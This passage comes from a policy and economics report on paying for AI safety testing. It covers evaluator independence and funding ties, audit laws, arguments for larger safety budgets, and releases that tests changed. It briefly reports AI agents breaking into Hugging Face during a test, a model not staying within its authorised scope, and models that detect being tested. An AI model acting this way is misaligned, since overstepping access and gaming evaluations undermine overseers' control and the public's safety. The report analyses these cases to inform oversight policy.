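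The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is less strict about payment, allowing fees that don't depend on the findings. It also refers to AEF-1, a standard for the terms of outside evaluations. METR contributed to that standard, and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter, so evaluators helped write their own rules. That is normal in a new profession, but the rules are weaker evidence of independence than if a public body had written them.

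Neither set of rules, as publicly described, seems to prevent a donor from owning part of a developer. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the fund's backers include Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. METR's ban covers developers' employees, and Tallinn is an investor. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

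The same newsletter reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced the charity's grants, but it also found no mechanism to rule that out.

These links are a possible route for influence, but Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed. There is also some evidence against such influence. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores developers' safety practices, and SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. But Anthropic still ranked first, and a low score may do a company little harm if all its competitors score lower.

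The overlap in staff also comes partly from the shortage that Barnes describes. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them learned how at a developer or alongside people who had worked at one. An evaluator that excluded everyone with that background would probably look more independent but find fewer problems. The overlap in donors is easier to reduce, because METR has shown that it can raise money from many sources.

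However, Bak-Coleman's point is about public trust as well as accuracy, and a good record only shows accuracy. His comparison with oil or tobacco is fair when it comes to trust, since few people would believe an inspector whose main donor owned shares in the company. Evaluators could publish their large donors' known investments in the developers they assess. Developers could also give access to at least one evaluator with different backers and let each evaluator publish its results. If the evaluators reached similar conclusions, people would have less reason to suspect that funding had shaped the results.

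### Laws that require audits

Until recently, developers hired outside evaluators only when they wanted to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) still describes outside assessments as something for developers, whose industry body it is, to use "where appropriate". Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing standards.

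Several laws and agreements now push developers towards outside evaluation, though few of them clearly create a paying customer.

| Measure | What it does | Status | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must have outside evaluators assess systemic risks, with exceptions | In use | The developer arranges the evaluation; funding not reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must commission compliance audits and publish summaries | Applies from 1 January 2028 | The developer |
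| California SB 813 | Sets up a framework for independent verification organisations | Signed in September 2026 | Not reported |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 | Not reported |
| White House accord | Encourages developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, September 2026 | Left open |
| FRONTIER Act | Would bring independent verification organisations into federal law | Introduced in July 2026 | Not reported |

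Illinois has created the clearest demand for outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers commission the audits, so they will choose and pay the auditors, much as companies do for their financial accounts. The state still has to make sure that the auditors are competent and independent. A compliance audit checks only whether a company is doing what the rules require, so a developer could pass while releasing a model whose abilities nobody outside the company had tested.

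Large developers can easily afford an audit. If one took six people four months at METR's rates, it would cost a company at the $500 million threshold between 0.2% and 0.3% of its annual revenue. Finding six qualified people will probably be harder. The law takes effect in 2028, which gives evaluators about a year to train more people.

Large accounting and consulting firms can hire much faster than small non-profits, so they may win most of this work. They are also more likely to sell other services to the companies they audit. An Illinois developer could comply on time by hiring a firm that fails the Evaluator Forum's test of independence, unless the state applies a similar rule.

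According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice can go without outside evaluators if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts, or if the model has already proved comparably safe. The first exception is sensible because there may be no evaluators available, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply, and "reasonable efforts" could mean anything from a long search to a few emails. A developer that does find an evaluator has to provide adequate access, which can include the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

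California's two laws deal mainly with who may call themselves a qualified evaluator. A registry makes auditors easier to find and compare, and a framework lets the state set conditions for verification organisations. Based on CNBC's report, neither law clearly requires developers to buy an audit, so the laws may increase the supply of recognised auditors before there is much compulsory work for them. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, although OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement.

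The policy non-profit Fathom came up with the idea of independent verification organisations and helped draft the relevant part of the FRONTIER Act. It proposes that the government license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

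An evaluator that is too lenient could lose its licence. But Fathom describes its plan as a marketplace, and if developers can choose among licensed groups, they may pick the most lenient one. To detect this, the licensing authority would have to repeat some of the tests itself or compare how often each group finds problems. It could also assign an evaluator to each developer and bill the developer, so that the evaluator could publish an unwelcome result without risking its next assignment.

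## How has the case for spending more been argued, and does it hold?

Advocates make four arguments for why developers, legislators and donors should spend more on evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring and incident reporting. They argue that developers have too little incentive to spend enough, that governments can't judge what they can't measure, that safety should take a fixed share of research budgets, and that testing costs little compared with training a model or suffering a disaster. Most objections are about whether more testing would reduce the risk, and whether the same money would reduce it more if spent elsewhere.

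### Harm to outsiders, help to competitors

The economic argument has three premises:

- Much of the harm from a model falls on people who are neither its developer nor its customers.
- A good test or safety finding also benefits competitors and the public, who pay nothing for it.
- A company spends on safety only as long as its own gain exceeds the cost.

If all three are true, developers spend less than would be best for society as a whole.

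The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the first premise with the example of sexual images made without consent, where the victim bears most of the harm. It adds that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defends the second premise on the grounds that safety research is expensive to start and its results spread easily, which is also the usual argument for public research grants. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calls the market outcome "almost certainly" inefficient and asks whether governments should tax AI processors to fund safety research.

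The third premise oversimplifies, because companies also lose money when their products misbehave. Tsoy (2026) models this mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer sells access to a chatbot to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, which bear the cost if it gives a customer bad legal advice. Both the developer and the businesses can pay for safety training. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer can still invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefit the businesses receive.

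Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. Accidents in the model cost companies money through lost reputation or penalties, so it omits harm to outsiders that costs the companies nothing. Including that harm would probably widen the gap. The economic argument therefore seems sound for developers, though we can't tell from it how much more they should spend.

The argument also applies more to some activities than to others. Every developer can use a published test or learn from a published incident, so each has good reason to let someone else pay. Monitoring mostly protects the developer's own service and customers, so a developer has more reason to fund it itself.

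Making developers pay for the harm they cause would also improve their incentives, without anyone having to set a testing budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do this, partly because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

### What governments can't measure

The Institute for Progress argues that lawmakers need to know what models can do to make good rules, but that developers keep much of this knowledge secret and the government has too few experts to find out independently. It concludes that the government should pay for its own testing body. After the release of Claude Mythos, the White House hastily set up a task force, but weeks later the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

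Other publications support the same premises. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on how far AI is automating AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called for governments to have comprehensive insight into AI development, including access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development.

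The premises are well supported, but they don't show that every gap needs a larger testing budget. The infrastructure agency lacked access to Mythos, and money for tests would not have provided it. Companies could also supply some of the missing facts at little cost, since they already have much of the information. In August 2026 the think tank IFP listed many of these facts, including how each company divides its computing between training, other research and customers.

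A test must also be able to change officials' decision about whether to allow a model's release, or it is worth nothing to them. When they would act on the result, a better test can help the developer as well. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so anyone relying on them needs a large safety margin. More reliable tests would allow a smaller margin, so regulators would hold back fewer harmless models.

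### A third of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues also made the best-known proposal for how much to spend, asking major technology companies and public funders to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. They argue that AI could cause extreme harm, that making models safe takes dedicated research because larger models won't solve the problems by themselves, and that the field neglects this work. As evidence of neglect, they cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They conclude that spending on safety should be comparable to spending on capabilities.

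Testing would get only part of the money. The paper lists nine research areas, three of which concern evaluation or risk assessment: testing for dangerous abilities, testing whether a model is inclined to use them, and judging the resulting risk to society. The others include making models more honest and reliable, understanding how they work internally, and defending society against misuse.

If a developer spends $9 billion a year on AI research, a third is $3 billion. Dividing that equally among the nine areas would give the three on evaluation and risk a total of $1 billion, about 12 times the Institute for Progress's budget for a fully equipped CAISI. At the $630,000 a year estimated earlier for a METR researcher, $1 billion would pay for nearly 1,600 people, almost 60 times METR's technical staff. No developer could hire that many qualified evaluators soon, so most of the money would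 have to go to computing, training new people or other kinds of safety research.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a developer that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so safety research gets one-eleventh of the computing used for research. Raising that to one-third would increase safety research's share of all computing from 5% to about 18%. If the extra came entirely from capability research, and research speed depended on the square root of computing, as in Gan's example, capability research would run about 14% slower at a given date and level of capability.

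Gan also estimates the benefit of more safety research, though under a different rule. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the developer does most of the extra safety work early. In the model, this lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%. These results show that a large reallocation could be worthwhile, but they are not evidence that it would be, because they follow from assumptions about how quickly research produces useful safety knowledge.

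A fixed share is easy to state and grows with the industry. OpenAI made a similar pledge in 2023, promising 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. But outsiders can't check such a promise without seeing the company's accounts. Gan also notes that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it sell better. Companies could therefore meet a one-third target partly by relabelling existing work.

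The share also doesn't depend on the risk. A developer of harmless translation software would have to spend the same third as a developer whose model can attack computer networks. Bengio and colleagues give no calculation showing that a third is better than a tenth or a half, and they acknowledge that technical work may not solve the problems in time. Their case for spending much more than the field did in 2023 is stronger than their case for this number.

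### Cheap compared with what?

Testing looks cheap compared with training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A $10 million testing programme would cost 1% as much as a $1 billion training run, and a serious accident or attack could cost far more than both. Advocates conclude that developers and governments should spend more on testing. The Institute for Progress's comparison of CAISI with a fighter jet relies on the same reasoning.

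These premises show that testing is affordable. To show that it is worthwhile, advocates also have to establish that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A simple formula includes this:

net benefit = *p* × *H* × *r* − *C*

Here *p* is the probability of harm without the extra spending, *H* is the cost of the harm, *r* is the share of the expected harm that the spending removes, and *C* is the cost of the spending. If spending lowers the probability to *p*′ and the cost of the harm to *H*′, then *r* = 1 − (*p*′ × *H*′)/(*p* × *H*). For example, if monitoring cuts the cost of the harm by a tenth without changing its probability, *r* is 10%.

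If a hypothetical model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $200 million. The table shows what an extra $10 million of testing achieves for different values of *r*.

| Share of expected harm removed (*r*) | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −$10 million | −$20 million |
| 0% | $0 | −$10 million |
| 1% | $2 million | −$8 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $0 |
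| 20% | $40 million | $30 million |

The negative value describes a test that makes managers overconfident, so that they release a model they would otherwise have held back.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for any of the four activities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on how well risk management works in practice "remains limited", partly because so few companies report incidents. For a test before release, *r* can at least be broken down:

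*r* = share of harm that comes after the test × chance that the test finds the danger × chance that the developer acts × share of that harm the action prevents

If the first factor is 80% and the other three are 50% each, *r* is 10% and the programme gains $10 million. If the developer instead acts on only one warning in ten, *r* falls to 2% and the programme loses $6 million, even though the test is just as good.

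A large enough harm makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, so the size of the harm is a poor reason to choose testing over the alternatives. If the damage were $1 trillion, the programme would need to remove only 0.05% of the expected harm to break even, and the same would be true of better locks on the data centre or more vaccine research.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a limit on information security spending that the economists Gordon and Loeb derived in 2002. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and is often much less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. In the invented example, the limit is $74 million. The incentive problem also applies here, because a developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage would have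 a limit of $7.4 million and would not buy the $10 million programme.

Jones estimates how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In the model's main example, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

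The recommendation doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own figures. Jones assumes that spending can cut the 1% risk by at most half a percentage point, and that spending a full year's GDP cuts it by a quarter of a point. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person. A year's GDP in the model is about $56,000 per person, so the spending costs more than twice what it saves. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective, return about 62 cents each. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a benefit measured in single years of income, which would make the benefit look ten times too large.

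If spending were ten times as effective, eliminating the same half of the removable risk would cost $5,600 per person, and the case for it would be strong. Jones recognises how much effectiveness matters. In a third of the paper's 10 million simulations, which varied the assumptions, the best amount to spend was zero, and correcting the units would presumably raise that share.

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), call underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as the most optimistic experts believe. But they compare a risky future with one in which the spending has removed the risk for certain, so their figure is the value of complete safety, which no laboratory or testing body offers.

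### Can a test make people less safe?

A developer may treat a passed test as proof of safety. Critics raise a version of this worry when they complain that red-teaming can become "security theater". A test could also give false reassurance if it doesn't measure the intended danger or if the model detects that it is being tested. In the formula, false reassurance reduces *r* and can make it negative.

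Better tests are only a partial answer, since even a good one can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues instead want developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its model will stay within acceptable limits. Regulators would have experts examine the case, and a passed test would be only one piece of the evidence.

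This answers the objection in principle, but it adds work, because the developer has to write the case and the government needs people who can find its faults. Without those people, more money could be spent and a regulator could still end up approving long documents that nobody has properly checked.

### Releases that tests have changed

Critics also object that developers pay for tests and release the model anyway. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024 had led a developer to withhold its model. Since then, OpenAI has delayed or changed several projects.

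| Project | Reason | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | It wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas | Delayed the release indefinitely |
| Training of Astra and later versions, summer 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Paused some training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities | Slowed the release, added tests and restricted the strongest functions |
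| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the planned October release |

The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it would expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model 27 days later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the case might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

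The training pause followed an incident caused by a test, so it is better evidence for investigating incidents than for testing. OpenAI introduced stronger isolation and monitoring before restarting the large run. In the 2025 case, OpenAI needed time to do the tests and had not announced a bad result. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

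Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Of the four cases, it is the closest to a test stopping a release. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The tests reduced the risk only if GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its limits more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra did, and outsiders would need access to check that.

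These cases show that test results sometimes matter, but not how often, since developers have little reason to publicise models they quietly dropped or warnings they ignored. All four also come from one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. A developer could publish a short record of each release decision, with the test results and what it changed because of them. This would cost very little and would help outsiders estimate how likely a developer is to act on results, which can decide whether testing is worth its cost.

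### Large companies and open releases

Many testing costs are the same for small and large developers. A $2 million testing programme adds 0.4% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, and 40% to the cost of one that took $5 million. If a law required the same programme for both, large companies would gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Solaiman warned in 2023 that powerful AI was already concentrating influence in a few well-resourced companies.

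Legislators can limit this by exempting less capable models. Bengio and colleagues want the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and few hurdles for low-risk academic work. The Illinois audit law instead exempts developers with lower revenue. Free software and publicly funded tests also help, because they turn part of each developer's fixed cost into a shared cost.

Strict rules can still reduce safety in other ways. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard led to more safety investment, but a strict one cut profits and could make the developer leave the market. Customers might then switch to a less careful foreign competitor, a possibility the model doesn't cover.

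Open-weight models are harder to exempt because their release is irreversible and so needs more testing beforehand, which a small group has less revenue to pay for. But open releases also let many more people examine a model, and Solaiman cautions that formal audits can't be the only check on a system. If the cost of testing discouraged open releases, the public would lose some of the unpaid scrutiny outside researchers now provide. The best compromise is probably to publicly fund tests of a few important open-weight models, although the developer would still have to accept a bad result.

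### Better uses for the money

A bank threatened by AI-assisted hackers may gain more from fixing its software than from another test of what the hackers' model can do. Protecting model weights from theft, preparing for pandemics and researching how to make models behave as intended may also do more good than further testing.

Testing and software repairs should be compared by how much expected harm the next dollar spent on each would remove. If another $10 million of testing removes 5% of the expected harm and $10 million of repairs removes 8%, the repairs are the better purchase. But testing can also make repairs more effective by showing which kinds of flaw a new model can exploit. If that raised the effect of the repairs from 8% to 14%, paying for both would remove more harm than spending all $20 million on either one at its original rate.

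Testing is therefore most useful when somebody is ready to use the results. This probably favours moderate spending on tests and larger spending on defences, because a few good tests can direct a lot of repair work, while the tenth test of the same ability adds little. The right amount is hard to estimate because nobody has published the returns on either. Safety research has a further advantage if its results also apply to later models. A test score applies to one version of one model, although the test itself may stay useful for longer.

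### Is release too late?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned of harm during training and internal testing, and considers release "no longer the important barrier for harm". In the formula, such harm reduces the share of expected harm that comes after the release test. If that share fell from 80% to 20% and nothing else changed, the invented programme would remove 2.5% of the expected harm instead of 10%, and would lose $5 million.

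Developers can respond by testing earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. At the PaperBench prices worked out earlier, testing ten versions during training at $28,000 each would cost $280,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Isolation and staff would probably cost more, because an early version may behave badly during the test. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

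Hobbhahn's point applies mainly to models that act against their developers' intentions. A fraudster or a novice trying to make a virus usually needs access to the model, so testing before release can still prevent much of the harm they would do. The objection supports moving part of the budget to earlier tests and better isolation, but it gives little reason to stop testing before release.

### Spending before the facts are settled

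IFP's August 2026 report makes a case for spending more that is meant to hold even if some fears about automated AI research prove wrong. It responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace such research. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. For example, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent speedup as of August.

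IFP therefore looked for "low-regret" policies, which should target only serious and irreversible harms and bring benefits or have few downsides even if the risks prove unlikely. They should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. The 23 resulting recommendations include laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers, at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and guidelines on when a developer should move resources away from risky research.

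This reasoning partly avoids the need to know *r*. Suppose a policy costs *C*, brings an everyday benefit *b*, and brings a further benefit *G* if the serious risk is real, which has probability *q*. It is worthwhile if

*b* + *q* × *G* > *C*

When *b* is nearly as large as *C*, people who disagree strongly about *q* can support the same policy. CAISI meets this condition fairly well, because its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be useful even if AI never automated its own development. Incident reporting meets it better, because collecting reports costs little.

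IFP doesn't estimate *b* or *C* for most of the 23 policies, so "low-regret" is a judgement, not a calculation. Some of the policies could have large downsides. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would reduce some companies' sales, and might make it harder to reach the agreements with China that IFP also wants to prepare. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and a testing body under political pressure could fail to meet the criterion of being hard to misuse. IFP also wants CAISI to subsidise computing for developers' alignment teams, which the computing budget in its original plan could hardly cover.

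Fist, Khan and colleagues admit in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the disadvantages. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 468* that the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which some of the policies would affect, so he has an interest in the matter, though his view isn't obviously self-serving.

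### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about factual questions that people could investigate, such as how often tests find real dangers, how often developers act on those findings, whether strict rules drive developers away, and whether another million dollars would reduce harm more if spent on testing or on security. Better records of incidents and release decisions would help answer most of these questions. They would help much less with another factual question, the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

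Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People may disagree about whether sharing powerful technology widely is worth some extra misuse. They also differ on whether customers should give up services so that more resources go to safety research, and on how to weigh a delay in new medicines against a small risk of disaster.

The weight given to future generations matters less to the case for spending more than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people alive today, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They reject the more demanding argument from the interests of future people as a guide for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. Their conclusion still holds only if the spending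 works, so people who care only about those now alive and people who care mostly about the distant future need the same missing evidence about *r*.

Facts and values are hardest to separate when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a critical ability, so it accepted a definite delay to avoid a possible harm. Someone who thought a month without a useful model was worse than risking that harm could release the model based on the same results.
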